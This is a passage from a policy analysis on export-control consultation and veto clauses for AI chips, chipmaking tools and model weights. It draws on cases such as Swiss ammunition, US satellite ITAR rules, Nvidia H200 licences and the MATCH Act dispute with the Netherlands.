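If B refuses to license an export to D, B's company loses the sale with or without a no-undercut rule, but the rule lets B's officials refuse with less fear that a company in A will fill the order. The protection is partial because A still makes the final decision on its own exports, and suppliers outside the regime need not consult.

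Equal treatment also requires members to control the same goods at the same level. GAO found that after the Wassenaar Arrangement revised its lists in December 2000, the EU adopted the changes within three months, while the United States took 15 months to adopt them all. For about a year, EU and U.S. companies worked under different rules.

A member can also relax its own controls before the others agree. Wassenaar's threshold for controlling fast computers was 28,000 on a common measure of speed. The United States already allowed exports of computers rated up to 85,000 to countries such as China, India and Russia without a licence, and in January 2002 it announced that it would raise this limit to 190,000. Several members accused it of acting alone, but Wassenaar adopted the same figure eight months later. A no-undercut rule could not have helped the other members' companies, because such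 a rule takes effect when a government refuses a licence, and these sales no longer needed one.

### What a notice reveals

Members can't check for undercutting unless they know what the others approved and for whom, but that information is also useful to competitors. In May 2002 the United States proposed that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group report their approvals. The members discussed the proposal in September, but State Department officials could not say whether it would ever take effect, because members worried about disclosing proprietary information.

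Even consultation about a refusal reveals commercial information. When A asks B about an order from D that B has refused, B learns that D is still buying and that A's company is close to a deal. The Australia Group lets a government withdraw a refusal, so B could withdraw its own and have its company make D a better offer. The Council of the EU says its online system has made specific destinations and end users more visible to member states, and that information would be as useful to a sales team as it is to licensing officers.

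GAO describes the worry about proprietary information but reports no case of a government passing a notice to a company. The victim would have trouble noticing such a leak, since a competitor can hear about a large order in many other ways. The risk is probably greater for AI chips than for most goods on the older lists, because the market has so few sellers and large buyers that a notice might identify the seller and the buyer even without naming them. A notice about 50,000 chips could also reveal when a cloud company plans to open a data centre and how big it will be. A competitor would probably want to know the price most, but licensing officers have little need for it.

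A government could also use the talks to delay a competitor's contract. A commercial motive is hard to prove, as the disputes in CoCom showed. Germany's long objection to Typhoons for Saudi Arabia also held up work for German factories, so commercial gain is an unlikely motive in that case. The temptation would be stronger for a government whose companies sell a rival product and supply no part of the delayed one.

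### Swiss ammunition

In 2022 Germany twice asked Switzerland for permission to give Ukraine 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for its Gepard anti-aircraft tanks. Germany had bought the rounds about three decades earlier. Buyers of Swiss arms had to sign a declaration that they would not pass the arms on without permission, a form of retransfer consent.

Switzerland refused both times. The Swiss Federal Council's *Ukraine* (2022) explains that Swiss law forbade exports to a country in an international armed conflict and that neutrality required Switzerland to treat both sides equally. The government also turned down Denmark, which wanted to send 22 armoured vehicles, and later Spain and the Netherlands. But it still let Swiss companies supply parts to German and Italian arms makers if the parts made up less than half of the finished product's value. A manufacturer could therefore use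 Swiss parts and avoid the Swiss veto by assembling the weapon in Germany.

Germany soon found another source. In February 2023 the German company Rheinmetall received an order for 300,000 Gepard rounds, 24 times the quantity Switzerland had withheld. Rheinmetall rebuilt a production line at Unterlüß that spring. Janes reports a further order for 180,000 rounds in December 2024, which Germany paid for.

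Other buyers also avoided Swiss suppliers. The Dutch parliament decided to stop buying Swiss arms, according to Swissinfo's *European nations snub Swiss-made weapons over Ukraine restrictions*. Germany kept Swiss companies out of the bidding for 100,000 camouflage nets, citing the ammunition refusal. The exclusion covered the whole European Free Trade Association, so it also shut out Norwegian companies. Peter Huber, co-owner of a Swiss company that makes cables for armoured vehicles, moved most of its defence work to Portugal, which eliminated half of the 120 jobs at its Swiss headquarters. Huber said in Bloomberg's *Switzerland’s Neutrality Is Holding Back Its Defense Industry* that customers placed new orders only if the goods were not made in Switzerland.

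The trade figures suggest that the damage was smaller than these cases imply. Swiss arms exports fell from 955 million francs in 2022 to 697 million in 2023 and 665 million in 2024, according to SECO, the Swiss economic affairs secretariat. But Swissinfo's *Switzerland eases arms export rules as its industry is shunned by Europe* notes that a 194 million franc contract with Qatar had ended, which could explain up to three-quarters of the first year's fall. Exports then rose to 948 million in 2025, mainly because of shipments to Germany. Still, Europe was rearming quickly, so Swiss companies might have sold much more without the refusals.

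The threat of losing customers still helped to change the law. Swissmem, the industry association, warned that the Swiss arms industry might disappear, and parliament voted in 2025 to ease the rules. Opponents forced a referendum, and on 29 November 2026 voters approved the change with 54.3 per cent in favour, according to The Straits Times' *Neutral Switzerland narrowly backs easing arms export rules*. Switzerland can now generally supply 36 partner countries even if they are at war. It will ask for a re-export declaration only when foreign policy, neutrality or security requires one, though the government keeps a veto, according to cash.ch's *Stimmbevölkerung öffnet Türen für gelockerte Waffenexporte*. Ukraine remains excluded. Supporters also cited European security, so the industry's fears were only part of the reason for the change.

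Chip buyers would find it harder than Germany did to start their own production. Rheinmetall needed only months to rebuild a line for an old type of ammunition, but nobody can set up production of advanced AI chips that quickly.

### American satellites

An older dispute concerns American communications satellites. Two US manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, had helped investigate the failures of Chinese rockets carrying their satellites, and officials feared that this had inadvertently aided China's missile programme. In March 1999, on Congress's orders, commercial satellites came back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons exports.

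Manufacturers then needed approval to discuss technical details with a customer, insure a satellite or ship it to a launch site. Congress formally had 30 days to review a sale, but questions usually had to be settled before the sale was submitted, and settling them could take months, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*. In 2003, according to the same essay, the operator Arabsat left its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, for the European company Astrium, mainly because it feared the rules would delay delivery. Telesat Canada, tired of the paperwork, also gave Astrium a contract.

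American manufacturers also declined to bid for an estimated three to six contracts outside China because they expected trouble with the rules. In the early 2000s the French company Alcatel announced an "ITAR-free" satellite, meaning one without controlled American parts. Its market share doubled to over 20 per cent between 1998 and 2004.

Researchers disagree about how much the rules harmed the American industry as a whole. *The Global Impact of ITAR on the For-Profit and Non-Profit Space Communities* (Dwyer, Gettliffe and colleagues, 2012) reports the steepest fall in market share. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) accepts that the share fell but argues that the rules were not the main cause.

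| Source | Market | US share before | US share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Review | Commercial satellites | 83% before 1999 | 50% by the mid-2000s |
| Dwyer and colleagues | Communications satellites in geostationary orbit | Over 70% in 1995 | Under 30% ten years later |
| Hoffner, from a US government study | Satellite manufacturing | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05 |
| Hoffner, from industry data | Satellite manufacturing | – | 69% in 2013 |

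Hoffner's best argument is that most of the decline in the US share came before the first ITAR-free satellite was launched in April 2005, and the statistics record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch. The telecommunications crash and recession of 2001 had already hurt American companies. The US share had also recovered by 2013, while the rules still applied, though Hoffner concedes that it might have been higher without them. The ITAR-free label doesn't explain why Arabsat and Telesat chose Astrium.

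Estimates of lost revenue depend on who made them. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, put lost satellite revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year, according to Breaking Defense. In a US government survey, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. That is about $0.6 billion a year, or 1 per cent of the space industry's revenue.

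Avoiding American parts was also difficult. The State Department found that the most profitable ITAR-free satellite model, by then sold by Alcatel's successor Thales, had contained American parts all along, because several American suppliers had neglected to get export licences. Thales had dropped the whole line by 2013. A designer of AI chips would find it even harder to avoid American controls, because the foreign direct product rule can also cover chips made with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts.

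### The H200 licences

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Other American chipmakers could also sell to approved Chinese customers, and the US government would receive 25 per cent of the revenue. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from FDD, a think tank that opposed the decision, describes the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the chip Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell there.

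Under terms the Commerce Department set in January 2026, it would review each application separately, and a company's shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity it sold to US customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The government would collect its share through a tariff on chips passing through the United States on their way to China.

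Few of the chips Washington had licensed by May reached China at first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. China allowed in the first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

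Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, a total for the whole Hopper family, which includes the H200. A 25 per cent charge on those sales would be $600 million. On 17 November the company said it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to use domestic processors, had not let them in.

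Meanwhile, Washington was trying to limit what its allies' chip-equipment makers sold to China. Eastland reports that ASML expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, and that the MATCH Act would restrict sales there by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The pressure had begun years earlier. *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, cites a January 2020 Reuters report that the Trump administration had pressed the Dutch hard to cancel a sale of chipmaking equipment to China.

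A European government could fairly call this a double standard, since ASML would have to give up sales to China while Nvidia sold there and Washington took a share. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association whose members depend on the transatlantic market, had already objected that the diffusion rule limited some EU members' access to AI chips and divided NATO allies. Washington could reply that a chipmaking machine helps China for many years, whereas an H200 soon falls behind newer chips. The distinction is reasonable, but the 25 per cent charge makes it harder to believe that security alone decided the policy.

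A consultation clause that bound all members equally would have required Washington to discuss the H200 licences with the Dutch before granting them. It would also have given Washington a say over rival chips from other members. A government that collects a quarter of the revenue from its companies' sales to China has a financial reason to object when another supplier wants to sell to the same customers.

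### Would buyers turn to Chinese chips?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Kessler said the H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia stood to profit from the sales, and the government Kessler spoke for would receive part of the proceeds.

The H200 episode only partly fits their argument. After Washington stopped blocking the chips, Beijing kept most of them out. Industry could reply that Beijing had learned from American controls since 2022 not to depend on Nvidia. But Beijing might have wanted its own suppliers anyway, and sales figures can't distinguish between the two explanations. Hoffner similarly notes that China launched a test satellite for its own navigation system in 2000 for reasons that had little to do with American export rules.

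The 2026 supply figures weaken the warning for buyers outside China, at least for now, because Huawei has few chips to spare for them. American AI companies were also short of chips, and in a 2026 analysis CNAS called production a binding constraint on the growth of computing power. A seller that lost D's order could therefore sell the same chips to someone else, an option satellite makers lacked in the slump after 2001.

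The warning will become more plausible as Chinese production grows, and the effect will also depend on whether all members use the same clause. Swiss and American customers could switch to other Western suppliers because those suppliers' governments had looser rules. If every member's chips carried the same veto, no member could advertise itself as the safer source, and all the diverted orders would go to suppliers outside the regime.

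Buyers would also face more governments that could object. If ten governments each blocked 2 per cent of sales independently, a buyer would have an 18 per cent chance of being refused. CoCom's members together refused only about 2 per cent of requests, since the objections came mostly from one country. But a company planning a data centre may worry about every government that could object, even those that rarely do.

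A veto on sales to China itself might limit Chinese chipmakers' exports, the opposite of what industry fears. CNAS argued in December 2025 that Chinese companies exported few AI chips because their limited output went to customers at home, and that large H200 sales to China would free some of it for export. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal four-fifths of Huawei's 2026 production target for the Ascend 950PR. If Beijing let them in, Huawei would have more chips to offer buyers like D.

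## Would they hold a regime together?

If suppliers can question one another's exports, they may come to trust one another's controls and match them. But one member could also use its power to paralyze the group. Russia in the Wassenaar Arrangement and China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) are the usual examples, but both used a veto over rules or membership, and neither could stop a sale. The best evidence on trust comes from chipmaking tools. The United States and the Netherlands first matched their controls by negotiation, but they are now fighting over an American bill that would impose controls.

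### Russia and the Wassenaar lists

SIPRI reports that Russia, one of Wassenaar's 42 members, has used its veto to block new entries on the control lists. Several major proposals have failed since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Members that wanted the controls wrote much the same ones into national law.

In September 2024 the United States introduced controls of this kind, with a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent ones. This gave other supplier countries a commercial reason to match the controls, because American companies could then sell them these goods without applying for individual licences.

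A drawback of the workaround is that governments act at different times and word their rules differently, and nothing commits the others to follow. A reluctant government can also cite the common list as a reason to wait. The Netherlands and Japan both restricted chipmaking tools on their own authority in 2023, so CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* goes too far in claiming that they cannot control items that Wassenaar does not. But CSIS is probably right that they prefer to act through the group.

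The Wassenaar Arrangement has problems besides Russia. CSIS reports that BIS has restricted its officials' travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut staff-level contact with other governments, and that many experts who negotiated earlier deals have left. A right to consultation does little for a government if its partner has no staff available to respond.

A frozen list would work especially badly for AI compute. Governments usually define controlled chips by performance, so a fixed threshold would cover more ordinary products as chips improve. Newer kinds of transfer, such as cloud rentals, would stay off the list.

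Governments could adopt the blocked list entries on their own, but under a veto over transfers, a government could not lawfully go ahead with a vetoed sale unless the regime allowed exceptions, as CoCom did. If Wassenaar had given its members such a veto, Russia could have objected to every Western arms delivery to Ukraine. The Western members would almost certainly have ignored the objections, and the regime might not have survived. Russia's conduct is therefore strong evidence against giving a transfer veto to a government whose aims the others oppose, but weak evidence that one would paralyse a small group of allies.

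### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

China used its veto in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to keep India from joining. India applied in May 2016, eight years after the group granted the exemption that let members sell it reactors and fuel, and is still not a member. The members discussed the application in Seoul that June without reaching agreement. China objected that India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and wanted the group to settle general criteria for applicants outside the treaty first. Pakistan, which had also applied, was outside the treaty too.

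India did get into the other three regimes, none of which includes China. It joined the missile regime in June 2016, Wassenaar in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. This suggests that China's seat is a large part of why India remains outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty also matters less to the other three. Friendly governments can obstruct too. Italy reportedly held up India's entry to the missile regime in 2015 because of an unrelated dispute over two Italian marines whom India was prosecuting.

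Exclusion from the Nuclear Suppliers Group has had little effect on India's trade, because the 2008 exemption still applies. But India has no part in the group's decisions. As a member, it could block Pakistan's entry and any later change to the guidelines.

The founders of an AI regime would choose one another, so a membership veto would matter mainly when a new supplier wanted to join. One founder could then keep that supplier out, and a supplier outside the regime would have no duty to consult anyone before selling to D.

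### Chipmaking tools by agreement

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers turned to deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older kind that can still make advanced chips if the factory exposes each wafer several times. The process costs more and wastes more chips, but Huawei's AI chips depend on it.

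The United States imposed broad controls on chipmaking tools in October 2022. In January 2023 it reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan that they would restrict their own companies' sales, but the three governments never published the terms. Japan's new licence requirements took effect that July. The Dutch requirements followed in September and covered ASML's NXT:2000 series and more advanced DUV machines.

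The understanding did not stop Washington from acting alone. In October 2023 it began restricting two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, because they contained some American parts, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report citing Reuters. Dutch MPs asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licences in both countries.

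In September 2024 the Dutch government brought the two models under its own licensing, using the American wording on lithography. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had done it "for our security". In January 2025 the government announced further controls, which reportedly included measuring and inspection equipment. According to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*, these also closely followed Washington's controls, and ASML would again apply to the Dutch authorities for licences.

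Both sides of the present dispute can cite this history. The Dutch government copied American restrictions when it could issue the licences itself. But it brought in the 2024 rule only after Washington had forced the issue 11 months earlier. It also left out servicing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Dutch and Japanese companies may still service machines in Chinese plants that they could no longer sell there, while American toolmakers may not.

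### The MATCH Act

Members of both US parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close such gaps by a deadline. The bill would require the administration to start talks immediately with allies that make critical chipmaking tools, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan. Those allies would have to stop selling the tools to China and a few other countries, and strictly license anything supplied to listed chip plants there, including repairs. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would extend American controls to its companies.

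News reports usually give the deadline as 150 days, the figure in the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a rewritten version that lead House sponsor Michael Baumgartner offered to his committee, sets a longer deadline.

| | Senate bill | House substitute |
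|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Once, by up to 90 days | Once, by up to 60 days |
| Condition for an extension | Ally is taking concrete, verifiable steps | Same |
| What triggers US controls | Ally has not matched, diplomacy is exhausted, and delay would materially undermine US security | Ally has not matched |
| Licences to service tools in listed plants | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
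| Lifting the US controls | Allowed once the ally's controls have the same practical effect | Same |

The Senate bill and the House substitute differ in substance, although ChinaTalk considers them identical apart from the Senate's friendlier tone. Under the Senate bill, an administration that wanted to avoid a fight with the Dutch could decline to certify that diplomacy was exhausted, and the American controls would not take effect. The House substitute has no such condition, though it gives allies more time and expires after five years.

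The deadline is short by past standards, but not impossible to meet. The Dutch government took 11 months to adopt the American controls on the two older machines. Its 2025 rules took effect about four months after Washington's December 2024 update, which is less than 150 days. The demand for a policy of refusal is harder to meet. An ally that matched it would still issue the licences, but Washington would have decided most applications in advance. If the ally later relaxed its policy, Washington would have to restore the American controls within 60 days of determining that it had done so.

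The bill reaches far into allied industry. It covers foreign equipment with any American content and lets Commerce restrict the American components that foreign toolmakers need. One Senate provision does accommodate an ally's interests by exempting existing plants in China from the countrywide ban if they are owned by companies from friendly countries. That should protect the Chinese factories of South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix.

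#### The Dutch and German objections

The Dutch government's main complaint is about who decides on the controls. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). His second remark was about the content of the controls, so a better procedure would not have removed every objection.

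China provided between 27 and 33 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025, depending on the count. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Other estimates put ASML's service revenue in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, or less than 5 per cent of total revenue, so Dassen was probably also counting lost machine sales.

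Germany's objection is partly industrial, since the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML. Zeiss warned that the bill would disproportionately burden European high-tech companies and could disrupt chip supply chains. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Ministers also raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. European critics also complain of a double standard over Nvidia's sales.

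Allies also fear retaliation. In 2025 American pressure contributed to the Dutch government's decision to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut Honda plants in Mexico, CSIS reports. Under decrees it adopted in 2026, China could also severely punish a foreign company for breaking a contract in order to obey another country's sanctions, IO+ reports. ASML could therefore be punished in one country for obeying another.

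The Dutch parliament told Congress that the MATCH Act risked undermining the technological advantage Washington wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Dassen expects the restrictions to make Chinese companies develop their own tools faster.

#### The sponsors' reply

The sponsors say that a deadline provides leverage in negotiations, and they promise equal treatment for American and allied companies (Office of Rep. Goodlander, *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*). The Senate text calls a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". The events of 2023 and 2024 give the leverage argument some support, because the Dutch adopted the controls that Washington had first applied alone.

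John Moolenaar, a co-sponsor who chairs the House committee on China, answered Dassen in a Dutch newspaper, saying that Beijing would "inevitably" use the machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. If he is right, the bill costs ASML sales it would soon have lost anyway. Dassen and Moolenaar both expect Chinese competitors to emerge, but they disagree about whether restrictions make that happen sooner.

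The sponsors' best evidence is the number of machines the existing rules allowed. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are thought to be running in Chinese plants. Šefčovič said there was "no leakage" from European controls. He may be right that companies obey the controls, but the sponsors object to how much the controls permit.

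It is less clear whether cutting off servicing would stop those machines. IO+ reports that output would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk notes that much of the maintenance staff is Chinese and would stay after ASML left, so a shortage of replacement lasers and other parts would probably hurt output more than a shortage of engineers.

#### The defence package

The sponsors attached the bill to the defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Three House committee chairmen called for this on 12 November, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma told parliament the link had made adoption much more likely and that undoing it was the government's priority. Support in Washington had grown after a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive that was unrelated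 to Dutch exports.

On 3 December, the day after the Dutch parliament's letter became public, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the measure needed from congressional leaders. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports that in a concession to toolmakers, the bill would no longer ban them from servicing restricted machines in China but would require them to get American permission. Congress had not yet published or passed the package, so it was unclear whether allies would have 150 days, 240 or some other period. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill at the G20 summit in Miami.

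Nobody can yet measure how much the bill would harm the alliance. No ally has left a regime or dropped a control because of it. But Washington has turned a disagreement with one supplier into a dispute with the EU, whose members control several other parts of the chip supply chain.

The dispute also shows the limits of a shared clause. The MATCH Act would give Washington something close to a one-way veto over the machines it covers. A mutual veto would be fairer, because the Dutch could also block American sales, but it would still take the final decision on ASML's exports away from the Dutch government. Consultation would leave that decision with them. Šefčovič offered closer coordination with Washington "through dialogue and on an equal footing", and the Dutch prefer case-by-case licensing and voluntary cooperation. But under a consultation clause the Dutch could listen to the Americans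 and keep servicing the machines, which the Act's sponsors want to prevent.

### Rival groups

Suppliers also have to consider what other groups offer. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. In a draft letter from August 2026, the US told 35 countries to choose a side. Only a handful of countries supply leading chips or the tools to make them, so most of the 35 must be buyers. A clause that covers only suppliers would give the buyers no say, and they would have good reason to avoid committing to either side.

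The Netherlands, a major supplier, is doing the same. In June 2026 it had been invited to join Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, while its minister Sjoerdsma was in Washington to argue against the MATCH Act, according to Techzine's *Minister Sjoerdsma onderhandelt in VS over gevoelige wet voor ASML*. On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill from passing. *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, in the Chinese state-linked newspaper Global Times, reports that he and his Chinese counterpart issued a declaration reaffirming the importance of consultations between their countries on export controls. As far as that account shows, the declaration gives China no say over particular Dutch licences, but in it the Netherlands endorses consultations with the main target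 of the controls.

Members' economic ties to China would matter more under a veto than under consultation. If ten suppliers could each block a transfer, Beijing would need to persuade only one of them to stop a sale of chips to Taiwan or Japan. It could press whichever member depended most on Chinese minerals or customers. Under a consultation clause, that member could object, but the seller could still go ahead.

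## How should a clause for AI be written?

Before settling the wording of a clause, suppliers would have to decide how much power to give an objector, from none to a veto over every sale.

### How strong should the clause be?

The best argument for having no clause is that governments face different threats and answer to different voters. A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that every country is "responsible for its own national security policy" and so for its export controls, according to Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). The same article quotes the Center for European Policy Analysis as arguing that Europe's main security problem is Russia, not China. Members that see different threats would also disagree about which buyers to refuse.

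Without a clause, though, a cautious supplier can lose a sale while the buyer still gets the goods. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* describes how Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold China sensitive equipment for Project 909, a chipmaking programme of the 1990s, while US regulators were still discussing whether to license US companies. Having no clause also favours the strongest supplier. Washington can restrict foreign companies' sales through its foreign direct product rule, while the Dutch have no comparable power over Nvidia. A small supplier that cares about its sovereignty may therefore gain from a clause.

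A right to consultation would give such a supplier a hearing and leave every government in charge of its own licences. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) notes that European governments criticised two large American subsidy laws, the Chips and Science Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, for a lack of prior consultation, and that transatlantic relations over AI probably reached their lowest point when the Biden administration introduced extensive export controls. Talks might have prevented some of that resentment. But an exporter can still ship after hearing every objection, as Russia did when it delivered fuel to Tarapur.

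A short standstill and a no-undercut rule would strengthen consultation without taking the decision from the exporter. If one state has to wait before exporting, another has time to respond, so the first state gains little by being the first to break ranks. Sceptics can object that a determined exporter will wait out the standstill. Exporters can object that any delay invites abuse, so the standstill's length and end date are important.

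Some transfers may justify a veto because a mistaken approval would have lasting effects. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats chipmaking tools more strictly than chips for this reason. AI chips are useful for only a few years, but a chipmaking tool can keep producing them for much longer. A country could join the treaty, build a chip industry with imported tools and then withdraw. Model weights are even harder to take back than tools.

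A veto on chipmaking tools alone would have uneven costs, because it would bind toolmakers in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States but leave Nvidia's exports unaffected. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs that its AI controls impose on allied economies. One way to spread the costs would be to cover both tools and the weights of the most advanced models, so that Washington also gave up some control over its AI developers.

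The case for a veto over every transfer depends on how bad a single mistake could be. The draft treaty is based on the belief that one country's creation of superintelligence could lead to human extinction, which would make it acceptable to block many sales to prevent one dangerous one. CoCom's members ran such a system, but they were enforcing an embargo they had already agreed on. Suppliers without a common embargo would be giving one another control over ordinary trade, which is hard to justify unless they expect a disaster on that scale.

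### What the published proposals provide

The draft treaty comes closest to a veto over transfers, but most members would not hold that veto. Parties would give a central technical body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, even within one country, and would need its approval. Chip sales among parties would have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-parties a presumption of denial. Even a sale of chipmaking tools between two parties would need a consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, which would weigh the risk that the recipient would divert the tools or leave the treaty.

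At first the Council would consist only of the United States and China, each with a veto over the technical body's decisions. It could invite other parties to join its discussions, so the Netherlands might join the discussion of a decision about ASML's machines but would have no vote. The treaty would also provide a general forum for consultation, but its articles on transfers give an ordinary party no right to call talks about another party's sale or to delay it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar option, in which members share a list of restricted destinations and in effect need a licence from an international authority.

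Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, set out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, has no consultation rule. Members would export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to states that complied with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. The test applies to the country rather than the buyer, so if D complied, A could sell the 50,000 chips to a company there even if B suspected that company of working for the army.

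Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export administration, and Emily Weinstein, then at Georgetown University, propose a fifth export regime among technologically advanced democracies (Wolf and Weinstein 2022). Members would jointly identify the goods, uses and buyers to control, and harmonise their licensing policies. In return, most US extraterritorial controls would not apply to exports from member countries. Wolf and Weinstein ask which lessons of CoCom a new regime should adopt or avoid, but leave the question open. Their 2023 follow-up, *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed*, lists ten standards for national agencies, one of which is to coordinate licensing "to the extent possible". Neither article proposes a right for members to be consulted about another member's sale, or to block it.

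CSIS goes a little further, recommending advance notification of exports and regular consultations that are "genuine exchanges, not formalistic", but no standstill or veto. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* proposes a "CoCom 2.0" for chipmaking tools, with the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan as members. It describes aligned controls and licensing policies, but not CoCom's power to block individual sales.

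A drafter could still use Wolf and Weinstein's offer of relief from American extraterritorial rules. The Dutch might accept a standstill on some of ASML's sales if Washington stopped requiring its own licences for those sales.

### Which transfers should count?

Drafters need a threshold for chips that covers dangerous orders without sending officials too many notices. The draft treaty would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. The American data-centre rule of November 2026 starts at about 750 H100s. The higher figure would probably suit a consultation clause better, because B has little reason to hold talks about every small laboratory. The notices would cover only a small part of the chip trade, since Belfield estimates that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips.

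The threshold should be set in computing power, because a buyer can combine many weaker chips. It should apply to the total that a buyer and its affiliates receive from all members over a year. Otherwise A could split the 50,000 chips into 70 orders of about 714 each without notifying anyone.

Cloud contracts could use the same threshold, applied to the capacity a customer rents at any one time. Weights need a test that doesn't depend on quantity, since a recipient needs only one copy. The draft treaty limits the computing power used in training because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. A clause on transfers would apply to finished models, so members could test them before transfer and require notice for any that passed a set level of skill at, for example, breaking into computers. The clause should cover the first publication of weights as well as private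 transfers, since neither can be undone.

### Who may object, and on what grounds?

The power to object could belong to every member or only to governments that supply something essential. Existing groups fit neither choice well. The Atlantic Council notes that Pax Silica's members include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which bring energy and capital, and Sweden, which makes telecoms equipment. If Pax Silica gave every signatory the power to object, some large chip buyers could object to sales to their rivals, while the Netherlands and Taiwan, which have not signed, could not object.

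A clause limited to the main suppliers would start with the five Belfield lists: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, but the draft treaty cites a precedent for including it. Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it could join a chip regime in a similar way.

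Drafters could also require a second member to support an objection before the standstill begins. If ten members each objected to 2 per cent of sales independently, this rule would cut the share of sales held up from about 18 per cent to less than 2 per cent. A member with a well-founded warning should easily find a second supporter, because the evidence would persuade others. Allies could still agree to back each other's objections, so the rule would reduce abuse but not end it.

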